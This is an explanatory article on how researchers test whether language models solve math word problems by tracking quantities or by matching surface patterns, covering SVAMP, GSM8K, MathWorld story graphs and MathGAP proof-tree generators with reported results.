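# Testing whether language models solve math word problems by tracking quantities or by pattern matching

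## The question and the two explanations being tested

A math word problem, or story problem, is a short narrative about quantities that ends in a numerical question. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict text, and the best of them can now do far harder mathematics than this. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts how a model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in May 2026. How such models arrive at their answers is much less clear, even for problems a ten-year-old can do. A model might keep track of who has what as the story unfolds, or it might respond to familiar words and familiar-looking problems without tracking any quantities.

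The trouble is that both routes often lead to the same number. Take this problem:

> Ana has 12 shells. Ben has 5 more shells than Ana. Ben gives Ana 4 shells. How many shells does Ben have now?

Anyone who follows the story works out that Ben starts with 12 + 5 = 17 shells, gives away 4 and has 13 left. A shallow rule that starts from the first number, adds the number that goes with "more" and subtracts the number that goes with "gives" also produces 12 + 5 − 4 = 13. The rule doesn't depend on whose shells are being counted, so it works only because the question asks about the person who gave shells away. If the question asked how many shells Ana has now, the correct answer would be 12 + 4 = 16, but the rule would still produce 13.

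So a correct answer to the original question is poor evidence of which method the model used. A hundred correct answers are not much better evidence if every problem asks about the giver.

### What each explanation predicts

Quantity tracking is the hypothesis that a language model represents the quantities in the story, updates them as events occur, and uses them to answer. The rival hypothesis, pattern matching, is that the model answers from surface cues or from the problem's resemblance to problems seen in training. A surface cue is a feature of the text, such as the word "more" or the position of a number, that often accompanies a particular arithmetic operation but does not determine which one is correct. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), which compares people and language models, describes pattern matching as retrieval, in which surface features trigger responses from training.

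Cues and resemblance can fail on different problems. To show this, the table below changes the shell problem and lists the answer each method would give. The cue rule also subtracts when it finds "fewer". The last column is for a model that has encountered the original problem and simply repeats its answer.

| Change to the problem | Tracking | Cue rule | Repeated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 13 | 13 |
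| Ana starts with 40 shells | 41 | 41 | 13 |
| The question asks about Ana | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| Ana gives Ben the 4 shells | 21 | 13 | 13 |
| "Ana has 5 fewer shells than Ben" replaces the second sentence | 13 | 3 | 13 |

A model that tracks quantities should change its answer only when the quantity the problem asks for changes. If it matches patterns instead, its answer should change with the cues, or become less accurate as the problem looks less familiar, regardless of whether the correct answer changes. No single row is enough to distinguish the two explanations. Changing the numbers catches a model that repeats the original answer, but a model using the cue rule would still answer correctly. A model that ignored the text would pass the rewording test in the last row.

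That is why experimenters like to pair a change that should alter the answer with one that should not. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) does this with number edits and paraphrases of school problems in several languages. To check the edits, the researchers gave both kinds of edited problem to Gemini-2.5-Flash, a strong commercial model. Its answers matched those it gave to the original problems typically less than 10% of the time after number edits, and often more than 95% of the time after paraphrases.

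The cue rule in the table oversimplifies pattern matching. A model that has read millions of problems could have learned a finer pattern, such as "add when the question names the receiver", and would then get Ana's 16 right. The more detailed the patterns one allows, the closer pattern matching comes to predicting the same answers as tracking. Researchers can test the pattern-matching hypothesis only if they specify in advance a particular cue or kind of familiarity and predict what should happen without it.

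### The same question about people

Psychologists asked this question about schoolchildren long before anyone asked it about software. The usual starting point is the theory that Walter Kintsch and James Greeno published in 1985. *Comprehending Word Arithmetic Problems* (Kintsch, 1983) gives an earlier account of it, using a story in which Joe has 3 marbles and Tom gives him 5 more. The reader breaks the first sentence into elementary statements and uses them to build a set of 3 marbles owned by Joe. The second sentence produces a "transfer set" of 5. A transfer needs a set before it and a set after it, so the reader looks for both. Joe's 3 marbles are the set before, and the question supplies the set after, whose size is unknown. The completed structure then triggers addition.

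The word "gives" triggers a subtraction in the shallow rule, but in Kintsch's model it sets up a group of objects with a new owner and a former one, so a question about either person has an answer. Kintsch also considered a text that adds that Tom's marbles are blue. The reader records the color as part of the text, but it doesn't change the representation used for the arithmetic. In *Understanding and solving arithmetic word problems*, Fletcher implemented the theory as WORDPRO, a program that simulates third graders solving simple problems.

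AI researchers tend to cite Kintsch and Greeno for the idea that people solve story problems by building a mental model of the situation, but the psychologists Gros, Thibaut and Sander classify the theory as a schema theory in *Semantic congruence in arithmetic* (2020). In a schema theory, solvers use repeated practice to learn structures shared by many problems, then find the one that fits a new problem and fill in the numbers. On that reading, the theory describes a kind of pattern matching that uses patterns of ownership and change rather than patterns of words.

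Schema theory has since lost ground to accounts in which the solver models the situation the problem describes. Gros and colleagues explain that one reason is that small changes in wording affect performance more than they should if solvers relied on stored structures. De Corte, Verschaffel and De Win reported in 1985 that 36% of children solved a problem that began by saying Bob got 2 cookies. When the text first mentioned that Bob already had some cookies, 55% solved it, although the arithmetic was the same.

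Some people try to solve word problems without thinking about the situation described. Hegarty and colleagues (1995) proposed in *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems* that unsuccessful solvers plan from the numbers and keywords they pick out, while successful solvers plan from a model of the situation. They supported this with data on where solvers' eyes rested and whether solvers later remembered a problem's meaning or its exact words. *Word problems*, a review by Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015), describes an extreme case in which researchers told 97 first and second graders that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of the children calculated an age from the two numbers.

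### SVAMP: catching solvers that relied on cues

In 2021, many researchers considered elementary math word problems nearly solved by machines. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, showed that the scores behind this belief were weaker evidence than they seemed. The solvers they studied were neural networks, smaller than those behind chatbots, that learned from collections of word problems to turn a text into an expression such as 8 − 3.

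The researchers first deleted the question from every test problem, leaving only the story. The best solver still produced the expected expression for 64.4% of problems in ASDiv-A and 77.7% in MAWPS, two standard collections. Always guessing the most common form of equation would have scored 21.2% and 17.7%. The researchers then built a solver with no information about word order. It scored 51.2% and 77.9%, usually by attending to a single word. Given a story about John delivering 3 letters at "every" house, it correctly multiplied to find the total for 8 houses. When the story gave the total of 24 letters and asked for the number of houses, it multiplied again and answered 72 instead of 8.

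Finally, the team created SVAMP, a set of 1,000 new problems, by varying 100 existing ones. Some variations change the question, some change the events, and some reorder the text or add a detail the answer does not need. One example is nearly the same as the shell problem: Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3. The team changed the question from how many pens Jack has to how many Mary has. The best solver, which had scored 82.2% on ASDiv-A and 88.7% on MAWPS, scored only 43.8% on SVAMP. It scored 78.3% on problems with two numbers in the text and 25.4% on those with three, so choosing which numbers to use was a large part of the difficulty.

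These results differ in strength. The missing-question result partly reflects the collections, because if a story stops after Jack has given away some pens, a careful human would also guess that the question is how many he has left. The question also made some difference, since the same solver answered 63.3% of the ASDiv-A problems it had missed once their questions were restored. The fall in scores on SVAMP is harder to explain away, since the new problems need no more arithmetic than the old ones. Lack of training on such problems accounts for some of the fall, because the best score rose to about 65% when the researchers added SVAMP problems to the training material. Patel and colleagues concluded from the solver without word order only that a high score on those collections could not rule out that a solver worked this way. They did not claim that every solver did.

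### GSM8K and written working

Later the same year, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a problem set that many later tests draw on (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). They paid people to write about 8,500 grade-school problems, each needing 2 to 8 steps, and set 1,000 of them aside for testing. They avoided problems built from a common template, so that success on the test problems would depend less on their similarity to the training problems. This makes superficial cues less useful, but it doesn't show how a model reached a correct answer. Cobbe and colleagues graded their models' solutions by the final number alone, and acknowledged that some solutions marked right would contain flawed reasoning.

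Having a model show its work reveals more than the final number. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes in ordinary language before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, elicited such chains by putting a few worked examples before the problem. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. The model answers 27 when it replies directly, and gets the correct 9 when it writes the steps. With this method, Google's PaLM model set new records on both GSM8K and SVAMP, beating the 2021 solvers' scores within about a year. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first of these.

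Written steps partly address the problem of lucky answers. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which an earlier Google model, LaMDA, had reached the correct answer on GSM8K. They found that the working was sound in 48 and that the other 2 were correct by coincidence. A line such as "Ben has 17 − 4 = 13" is better evidence that a model is tracking quantities than the answer 13 alone, but researchers disagree about how closely written steps reflect the computation that produces the answer.

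### Possibilities in between

A model might also fall between perfect tracking and pure pattern matching, tracking quantities but making mistakes. *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (2024) divides the work into understanding the text, planning the solution and carrying it out, and a model could do the first two well and then add 12 and 5 wrongly. In 2021, OpenAI's models miscalculated so often that Cobbe and colleagues gave them a calculator. A noisy tracker should make more mistakes as stories get longer or numbers get bigger, and its wrong answers should vary. Asked about Ana, it might say 15 or 17. Repeated answers of 13 would point toward the cue rule, although a model that tracked both children correctly but reported the wrong child's number would also say 13.

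A model might instead track quantities only in familiar cases. It would track the shells one child gives another, but rely on cues when the objects or the order of events were unusual. Tests that use only ordinary stories would not reveal this.

People also seem to use something like pattern matching. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave everyday cause-and-effect questions to 142 people and 46 language models. Both groups did well when asked whether soup on a stove got warmer or colder after someone turned the stove on. Both did much worse when the soup was on the table instead. People averaged 71% overall. Two strong models scored 87% and 90%, though their errors looked less like human ones.

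Studdiford and Lupyan point out that uneven results like these have several possible explanations. The solver might reason from a proper model of the situation but run short of time or memory, or have an abstract ability that shows only in some cases. They favor pattern matching as the explanation for both people and machines, and their evidence includes more than accuracy. When they disturbed the internal units of language models, they found that the units sensitive to specific content were mainly responsible for human-like answers. They didn't test arithmetic, so their results don't show how a model handles Ana's shells, but they do undercut the assumption that a solver with real understanding would never be misled by an irrelevant detail.

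Specialists in the newest models are divided too. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed a well-known set of critical results from 2025 as the product of a training quirk in now-obsolete models. Both could be partly right, since the way models solve problems may have changed from one generation to the next.

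### Two things called a world model

The phrase "world model" has two meanings here. Studdiford and Lupyan, like many psychologists, use it for a structured representation inside the reasoner that preserves how things in the world relate and guides behavior. A story world model, by contrast, is a formal description of a story, written by researchers, that records who has how much of what and how those quantities are related and change. *World Models for Math Story Problems* (Opedal, Stoehr and colleagues, 2023) represents this description as a graph. For the shell problem, the description would record that Ana starts with 12 shells and Ben with 17, that Ben gives Ana 4, and that they end with 16 and 13.

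Only the researchers have that description, since a language model sees just the sentences. The model could answer every question correctly without containing anything that resembles the graph, and it could also track quantities in a form that nobody would recognize as a graph. Assuming that the model contains the graph would repeat an old mistake in computer science. In 1976 Drew McDermott, quoted in Quanta Magazine, complained that colleagues named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed that the program understood.

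With the story world model, researchers can know the correct answer for every version of the story. They can change the giver, the question or a number in the description, and work out what the answer must be before looking at the language model's.

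## Writing a story as containers, quantities and transfers

Opedal and colleagues' MathWorld describes a story as a graph. The nodes hold the quantities, and the arrows between them show how the quantities are related. The arrows also correspond to equations, so a program can calculate the answer from the graph alone.

### Containers

Each node is a container. For "Ana has 12 shells", the container's owner is Ana, the kind of thing she owns (the "entity") is a shell, and the quantity is 12. If the story doesn't state a number, the quantity is a variable such as x. Containers can also have an attribute, such as "red" in "red apples", and a unit, such as "liter" in "liters of water". The attribute is optional, and so is the unit unless the entity is something people measure rather than count. If the story mentions no owner, the owner is "World".

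Filling in these slots takes some interpretation. For example, "Will had 83 dollars" becomes a container with the entity "money" and the unit "dollar", although the word "money" doesn't appear.

A container describes a single moment. When Ben gives shells away, his old number stays in the graph and he gets a second container for the new one. Researchers can therefore test a language model on both the 17 shells Ben had before the gift and the 13 he has afterward.

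### Four kinds of arrow

| Relation | Example | Direction of the arrow | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Ben has 17 shells and gives away 4 | From Ben's shells before to Ben's shells after | 17 − 4 = x |
| Comparison | Ana has 12 shells and Ben has 5 more | From Ana's shells to Ben's shells | 12 + 5 = x |
| Rate | Ana packs 12 shells into boxes of 4 | From her shells to her boxes | 12 ÷ 4 = x |
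| Part-whole | Ana has 7 white shells and 5 brown ones | From each color to the total | 7 + 5 = x |

In MathWorld, the arrow for a transfer runs forward in time, not from giver to receiver. It connects two containers that match in everything except possibly the quantity, and it is labeled with the amount transferred and the name of the sender, the recipient or both. If Alice eats 3 apples, she is the sender and there is no recipient. If a cafeteria buys 49 apples, there is only a recipient. A gift changes what two people have, so it needs two arrows, one for each person. The equation subtracts the amount from the sender's quantity and adds it to the recipient's.

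Comparisons come in two types, addition and multiplication. Multiplication covers sentences like "Alice is twice as old as Bob". There is no subtraction type, so "Ana has 5 fewer shells than Ben" gives the same arrow as "Ben has 5 more shells than Ana". Both mean that Ana's number plus 5 equals Ben's, which is why the rewording at the bottom of the earlier table doesn't change the correct answer.

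The operation in the equation can also differ from the one the solver needs. In one example from Opedal and colleagues, James has 232 balloons, Amy has 101, and the question is how many more James has. The comparison gives 101 + x = 232, so the solver has to subtract even though the text contains "more". The same can happen with rates. If Lansing has 25 elementary schools with 247 students each, the equation is x ÷ 247 = 25, and the solver has to multiply to find x.

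Unlike the other relations, part-whole doesn't give an equation from a single arrow. The program needs all the parts before it can set their sum equal to the whole.

### The shell problem as a graph

MathWorld builds its graph one sentence at a time. The shell problem takes four steps.

| Sentence | What it adds to the graph |
|---|---|
| Ana has 12 shells. | A container for Ana with 12 shells |
| Ben has 5 more shells than Ana. | A container for Ben with x shells, and a comparison arrow from Ana's container to his, with the quantity 5 |
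| Ben gives Ana 4 shells. | A second container for Ana with y shells, a second container for Ben with z shells, and a transfer arrow from each person's first container to their second, with the quantity 4 |
| How many shells does Ben have now? | A pointer to z |

The graph as it stands after a given sentence is the "state" at that sentence. The variable that the question points to is the "reference variable", here z. The arrows give three equations:

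12 + 5 = x

12 + 4 = y

x − 4 = z

To solve the equations, the program starts from the reference variable, z. The only equation containing z also contains x, so the program looks for another equation with x in it, finds that x is 17, and substitutes that to get z = 13. It never calculates y. If the question asked about Ana, the reference variable would be y, and the program would get 16 without calculating x. The children have 29 shells in total both before the gift (12 + 17) and after it (16 + 13), because the gift only moves shells from one child to the other.

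When the question is changed from Ben to Ana, only the pointer in the graph moves, and the cue rule has no similar pointer.

This way of solving equations has to find the unknowns one at a time. It could not solve "Ana and Ben have 29 shells together, and Ben has 5 more than Ana", because both equations contain both unknowns. Opedal and colleagues accepted this limitation because the simple stories they were studying don't need simultaneous equations, and their method is faster than the general one.

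### Faithful, complete and correct graphs

A graph is *faithful* if it represents what the text means. It is *complete* if its equations are enough to calculate the reference variable. A complete graph is *correct* if the calculation gives the right answer.

A graph can have some of these properties without the others. If the story never mentioned how many shells Ana had, a faithful graph would be incomplete. If someone mixed up the sender and the recipient, the graph would be complete but incorrect, because Ben would end up with 17 + 4 = 21 shells. A graph can also be correct without being faithful. Someone who forgot to record that Ana received the shells would still get the right answer for Ben, 13.

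### Why order and time matter

If a story contains only comparisons, the sentences can come in any order. "Ben has 5 more shells than Ana. Ana has 12 shells" still gives Ben 17. A transfer changes this. Consider the shell problem with its middle two sentences swapped:

> Ana has 12 shells. Ben gives Ana 4 shells. Ben now has 5 more shells than Ana. How many shells does Ben have now?

The comparison now applies after the gift, when Ana has 16 shells, so Ben has 21 and must have started with 25. The numbers and the gift are unchanged, but the answer has gone from 13 to 21. In the graph, the comparison arrow now joins the two later containers instead of the two earlier ones.

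The transfer arrows imply the order of these moments, which the graph doesn't number. Opedal and colleagues had to make the order explicit when they translated MathWorld into first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties. In the translation, a transfer leads to a container one time step later, while the other three relations hold between containers at the same time. The translation also treats quantities as the sizes of sets, so Ana's shells after the gift are the set she had before combined with the set she received. This is close to Kintsch's account of how children understand such stories.

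A later version of the formalism puts a timestamp on every fact. Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, describe stories as logic programs, which consist of facts and rules for deriving more facts. In a slightly simplified notation, the shell problem has these facts:

```
cont(Ana, 12, shell, 1)
comp(Ben, Ana, 5, shell, 1)
transfer(Ana, Ben, 4, shell, 1)
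```

The first line means that Ana has 12 shells at time 1, and the second that Ben has 5 more than she does at time 1. In the third line the recipient comes first, so it means that Ben gives Ana 4 shells. Three rules then produce the remaining quantities:

- If A has X things at time T and B has Y more than A at time T, then B has X + Y at time T. This gives Ben 17 shells at time 1.
- If A has X things at time T and receives Y, then A has X + Y at time T + 1. This gives Ana 16 shells at time 2.
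- If B has Z things at time T and gives away Y, and Z is at least Y, then B has Z − Y at time T + 1. This gives Ben 13 shells at time 2.

The timestamps are needed because the comparison changes when Ben gives the shells away. He has 5 more than Ana before the transfer and 3 fewer after it. Without timestamps, a program could add 5 to Ana's new total and calculate that Ben has 21. It would also contain two conflicting facts, that Ben has 17 shells and that he has 13. With timestamps, both facts are true at different times, and a contradiction can be defined exactly as two different quantities for the same owner and the same kind of thing at the same time. In the 2025 version, Opedal and colleagues use only sets of facts from which no such contradiction follows.

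Suppose a third child, Cara, has 6 shells at time 1. Readers would assume that she still has 6 after Ben's gift to Ana, but because each fact is timestamped, the three rules don't imply it. Logicians call this the frame problem. The 2025 version handles it with an extra rule that carries a fact forward to the next time step unless a transfer affects it.

A language model gets none of these timestamps. The researchers turn the facts into sentences such as "Bob gave 2 apples to Alice", where only the verb tense indicates time. A model that tracks quantities has to work out the order of events from the text.

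### How well people agree on the graphs

A formal description is only useful as an answer key if trained people reading the same story produce the same description. Opedal and colleagues tested for this agreement while building their dataset, which contains 1,019 problems and 3,204 logical forms. A logical form is the written version of what one sentence adds to the graph. They took 411 problems from ASDiv-A, 391 from MAWPS and 217 from SVAMP.

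Two students from technical universities in India drew the graphs after a training period in which they discussed their mistakes with the researchers. They couldn't see a problem's question until they had finished the rest of the story, and they were told to include everything that fitted the formalism, whether or not it seemed useful. These precautions matter for tests with irrelevant facts, because an annotator who knew the question was about Ben might have left out someone else's shells.

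Both students worked on the same 125 problems. For 107 of them, their two graphs had the same shape and the same kinds of relation, which Opedal and colleagues call weak equivalence. For 61, the graphs also matched in every property, such as names, numbers and units (strong equivalence).

Weak equivalence can miss differences that change the answer. Swapping the sender and recipient in the shell problem leaves the shape of the graph unchanged but moves Ben's answer from 13 to 21. Strong equivalence is too strict for testing because it also counts harmless differences. "Carrot sticks" could be an entity called "carrot stick", carrots with the unit "stick", or sticks with the attribute "carrot", and the arithmetic would be the same. A measure that gives partial credit for matching parts of the two graphs scored 0.91 out of 1 with properties included and 0.97 without them, so graphs that didn't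 match exactly were usually still close.

Of the 18 problems on which the students drew different structures, 7 had more than one reasonable reading and the other 11 involved errors. Opedal and colleagues expected their later checks to catch 9 of these 11. The checks included running the solver on each graph and comparing its answer with the known one.

Opedal and colleagues found that MathWorld could represent many GSM8K problems, but the students couldn't annotate them reliably, so the dataset doesn't include them. This is a serious gap because many later tests start from GSM8K. The human agreement figures apply to shorter and simpler stories.

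### Translating stories into graphs by machine

If a language model represents a story in something like this form, it might be able to write the graph down. In January 2023, Opedal and colleagues tried this with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. They gave it 50 example sentences with their logical forms, then had it translate new problems sentence by sentence. A separate program assembled the graph and used it to solve the problem.

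| Collection | Complete graphs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 50.7% | 33.8% |
| ASDiv-A | 43.3% | 26.9% |
| SVAMP | 33.3% | 11.1% |

Codex did badly even on MAWPS, the easiest collection. Only about half of its graphs for those problems could produce an answer, and about a third of those answers were wrong. A typical mistake was swapping the sender and recipient of a transfer. Codex did best on problems with transfers and rates and worst on part-whole problems, where the text often doesn't state the relation. Its low score on SVAMP may be partly due to the prompt, because all 50 examples came from the other two collections.

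The results are weak evidence that Codex couldn't follow the stories, because the experiment mostly measured whether it could write a problem's MathWorld graph, which is a different skill from solving the problem. Codex had to use an unfamiliar notation correctly in every sentence, and one mistake could ruin the answer. GPT-3, a related OpenAI model, got 69.4% of the problems from the same three test sets right when the researchers simply asked it the question.

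Newer models are much better at similar translations. In *Generating Pedagogically Meaningful Visuals for Math Word Problems*, Wang, Rutkiewicz and colleagues (2025) first had language models turn each story problem into a tree of containers and operations, so that it could be drawn as a picture for primary school pupils. They took their idea of a container from MathWorld. OpenAI's o3-mini got the operations and quantities exactly right on 91.05% of 257 problems, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so on 72.76%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, improved from 3.11% to 80.54% after the researchers trained it on examples, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in learning the format.

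These scores aren't comparable with Codex's. The problems were for grades 1 to 3, and another OpenAI model, o1-mini, drafted most of the reference trees before two researchers checked them, which may have favored o3-mini. More importantly, the trees represent the calculation rather than the events. For the shell problem, the tree would be (12 + 5) − 4 and would not include the 16 shells Ana ends up with. A model could produce this tree by relying on the words "more" and "gives", so a correct tree is weaker evidence of quantity tracking than a correct MathWorld graph.

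*From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) also uses translation, but to filter generated problems. GPT-4 wrote word problems from symbolic descriptions, then translated them back without seeing the originals. The researchers discarded any problem whose translation failed the comparison with the original description. When they checked 245 problems by hand, they found 30 that didn't match their descriptions. Back-translation had caught 25 of these but had also rejected 7 good problems. It is accurate enough to be a useful filter, but not to replace an answer key.

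*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has small language models (2 to 4 billion parameters) write a graph of the calculation for problems from GSM8K and other collections. A program then runs the graph and takes the value of the last node as the answer. Here too the graph contains the steps of a solution, whereas a MathWorld graph represents the situation, including parts the solution doesn't use.

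None of these projects repeats the Codex experiment, so we can only guess how current models would do on it. They would probably do better than Codex, since o3-mini did well on a related task.

### What the graphs leave out

MathWorld covers stories that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It can't represent negative statements or inequalities such as "Ben has at least 10 shells". It also can't represent comparisons between two transfers, as in "Ben gave Ana 2 more shells than he gave Cara", or long chains of possession, such as the pages of a book on a shelf in someone's house. These restrictions are tolerable for testing because plenty of stories fit within them, but results on MathWorld stories cover only some kinds of school word problems.

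Unstated knowledge causes more trouble. If a story mentions tables and chairs and asks about furniture, the reader has to know that tables and chairs are furniture. Opedal and colleagues told their annotators to represent only what the text made explicit, so some of the graphs in the dataset are incomplete. They also discuss a problem, adapted from GSM8K, in which Zack gives his 3 friends 20 marbles each and keeps 5, and the question is how many he had at first. The answer is 65, but the text never states that Zack had any marbles before he gave them away. Readers infer this without noticing, but a program that builds the graph has to create a container for something that no sentence mentions.

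Some sentences also have more than one faithful reading. In one problem from the MathWorld paper, James eats 22 carrot sticks before dinner and 15 after, and the task is to find how many he ate. Reading this as a part-whole relation gives the answer directly, 22 + 15 = 37. It can also be read as two transfers, in which James starts with an unknown number of carrot sticks and loses some twice, but that graph is incomplete unless one assumes that he had none left at the end.

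Ambiguity is mostly a problem for researchers who start with a text and look for its graph, because those who start with the formal description can choose sentences that avoid it. For the 2025 version, Opedal and colleagues wrote sentence templates by hand so that no sentence could express two different facts, which lets a simple program convert each sentence back into the formal description. The resulting stories sound plain and repetitive, and a language model that handles them well may still have trouble with the way people ordinarily write.

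## Generating new problems from proof trees

The MathWorld annotators started from published stories. A generator program instead creates the formal description first and then turns it into a story.

One reason to generate problems is that researchers need many of each length to test how a model handles longer calculations, and GSM8K doesn't have enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated in *GSM-∞* that most of GSM8K's test problems need 3 or 4 operations and that only 26 need exactly 8. A program can write as many 8-step or even 80-step problems as researchers need. It also produces the answer and every intermediate quantity, so nobody has to annotate the problems.

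The other reason to generate new problems is that a model may have seen GSM8K's test problems in training, because the dataset has been public since 2021. A new story built from random names and numbers is very unlikely to be in any model's training text, although similar stories may be.

### From the answer back to the story

Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues (2024), in *MathGAP*, generate stories from proof trees. A proof tree shows the steps from the stated facts to the answer, with the facts as leaves and the answer as the root. Here is a small one, drawn sideways:

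```
Cara has 20 shells                        answer
├── Ben has 17 shells                     derived
│   ├── Ana has 12 shells                 stated
│   └── Ben has 5 more shells than Ana    stated
└── Cara has 3 more shells than Ben       stated
```

Every step toward the root has to follow an inference rule. In a slightly simplified notation, with the premises above the line and the conclusion below it, the rule for comparisons is:

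```
cont(A, X, shell)     comp(B, A, Y, shell)
------------------------------------------
          cont(B, X + Y, shell)
```

This is the earlier comparison rule without its timestamps. It adds the difference to A's number to get B's, and the tree uses it twice. A solver that added up every number in the story would also get 20, so a useful set of problems needs comparisons with "fewer" as well as "more", which requires a second rule that subtracts the difference.

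The part-whole rule covers questions about totals:

```
cont(A, X, shell)     cont(B, Y, shell)     cont(C, Z, shell)
-------------------------------------------------------------
              total(A, B, C, X + Y + Z, shell)
```

If A has X shells, B has Y and C has Z, then together they have X + Y + Z. The rule works for any number of people.

People normally use such rules to get from facts to conclusions, but MathGAP runs them backward:

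1. The program samples a logical form for the answer, such as "Cara has 20 shells".
2. It picks a rule that could produce this conclusion and makes up premises that fit. Here it chooses the comparison rule and decides that Ben has 17 shells and Cara has 3 more.
3. It does the same for a premise that it wants to derive instead of stating. Ben's 17 becomes Ana's 12 plus 5.
4. When the tree reaches the size the researchers asked for, the program stops. Whatever is then at the leaves becomes the stated facts.
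5. Templates turn the leaves into sentences and the root into a question. The nodes in between become a worked solution.

The story in the example reads, "Ana has 12 shells. Ben has 5 more shells than Ana. Cara has 3 more shells than Ben. How many shells does Cara have?" The worked solution inserts each derived quantity where it arises, beginning with "So Ben has 12 + 5 = 17 shells." Researchers can show these solutions to a model as examples, train a model on them, or compare them with the steps a model writes.

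The backward method is not specific to arithmetic. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) applies it to statements such as "Alice is a cat", expanding a conclusion until the proof reaches a set depth.

Zhou and colleagues' program instead starts by making a random network of variables, with arrows showing which quantities help determine others. It then picks one variable to ask about and counts the operations needed to calculate it. It can also hide some of the starting values, so that the solver has to work back from a total to one of its parts.

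### Depth, width, shape and order

A proof tree gives researchers several ways to make a problem harder, and these put different demands on a solver.

| Property | Definition | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | The number of steps on the longest path from a leaf to the root | Cara's problem has depth 2 |
| Width | The number of leaves, which is the number of stated facts | Cara's problem has width 3 |
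| Linear shape | No step uses more than one derived quantity | Cara's problem, where the last step uses only Ben's 17 and a stated fact |
| Nonlinear shape | At least one step combines two or more derived quantities | "Ana has 12 shells. Ben has 5 more than Ana. Cara has 6 shells. Dan has 4 more than Cara. How many do Ben and Dan have together?" |
| Order | The sequence in which the story states the leaves | "Cara has 3 more shells than Ben. Ana has 12 shells. Ben has 5 more shells than Ana." |

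In a chain of comparisons, depth and width grow together because each extra step needs one extra fact. In part-whole problems, width can grow while depth stays the same. For example, a question about the total for ten people has width 10 but depth 1.

Width on its own is a poor test of quantity tracking. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) point out that a solver can answer a part-whole problem by adding up all the numbers, without keeping track of who owns what. A model that fails on a very wide problem may only have skipped a number or added wrongly.

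A linear problem demands only a little more. The solver carries one running quantity from sentence to sentence, and it can discard Ana's 12 once it has calculated Ben's 17. In the nonlinear example, it has to keep Ben's 17 while it works out Dan's 10. This is much closer to what quantity tracking is supposed to be, which makes nonlinear problems the most interesting part of MathGAP.

Changing the order of the sentences also tests whether a solver can handle a quantity it can't calculate yet. When the sentence about Cara comes first, the story compares her with Ben before it gives any information about Ben. A solver that keeps a single running total can't use the sentence at that point, but one that can hold a place for Cara's unknown number is unaffected. The answer is still 20 because the story contains no transfers.

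### What the MathGAP experiments found

MathGAP generated 400 problems for each test set. The linear problems had depths of 6 to 10, the part-whole problems had widths of 7 to 11, and the nonlinear problems had depths of 3 to 6. For the order test, the program moved one sentence to the front of the story.

The team also tested four versions of the prompt. The first contained no examples, the second contained examples of the simplest kind, the third contained a range of problems easier than the test problems, and the fourth contained examples as complex as the test problems. The second and third versions test whether a model that has been shown the rules on small problems can apply them to larger ones.

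Most of the models became less accurate as the proofs got deeper and wider. The decline was steeper for nonlinear problems, which were hard even for GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available. Moving one sentence also affected accuracy. This last result may be the most informative, because moving a sentence leaves the facts, numbers, length and answer unchanged, whereas a deeper problem is also longer and has more arithmetic.

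The results for the prompts are harder to interpret. Examples as complex as the test problems didn't always help, and giving no examples or a range of easier ones sometimes worked as well or better. If the models were solving problems by copying the structure of a worked example, one with exactly the right structure should have helped most. This is evidence against the crudest version of pattern matching, but the models may still have relied on patterns from training. They also got some of the most complex problems right, which led the team to describe the models' generalization as noisy.

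Reasoning models were released during this work. OpenAI's o1 at first scored 0.25% on nonlinear problems of depth 7. These problems run to 170 sentences, and o1 used up its allowance of tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) before finishing. With a larger allowance, it scored 76.5%. The team then made a harder set with shuffled sentences, on which o1 scored 5% and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, scored 11%.

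The first o1 score was almost entirely an artifact of the token limit, though it would have looked like overwhelming evidence that the model couldn't reason. Zhou and colleagues also found that, on their easiest problems, the strongest models wrote such long solutions that they hit their output limits, and accuracy dropped suddenly for reasons unrelated to ability. Any report that a model "collapses" on very long problems first needs checking for whether the model hit its output limit.

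The 5% and 11% results are harder to dismiss, because shuffling adds no facts or arithmetic. Still, hardly any human could solve a shuffled story of that length without pencil and paper, so a model that fails on one could still track quantities quite well in stories of ordinary length.

### Later models and similar generators

These are all early results from models that are now old. Tests with related generators show how quickly models' limits changed. The table gives some of the scores Zhou and colleagues reported in early 2025 on their hardest type of problem, using stories without added filler.

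| Model | Operations at which accuracy first fell below 50% | Average accuracy up to 30 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 50 | 84% |
| o3-mini | 70 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 94% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, released less than a year apart, both get worse as problems get longer, but GPT-4o starts to get worse at a length that a patient schoolchild could manage.

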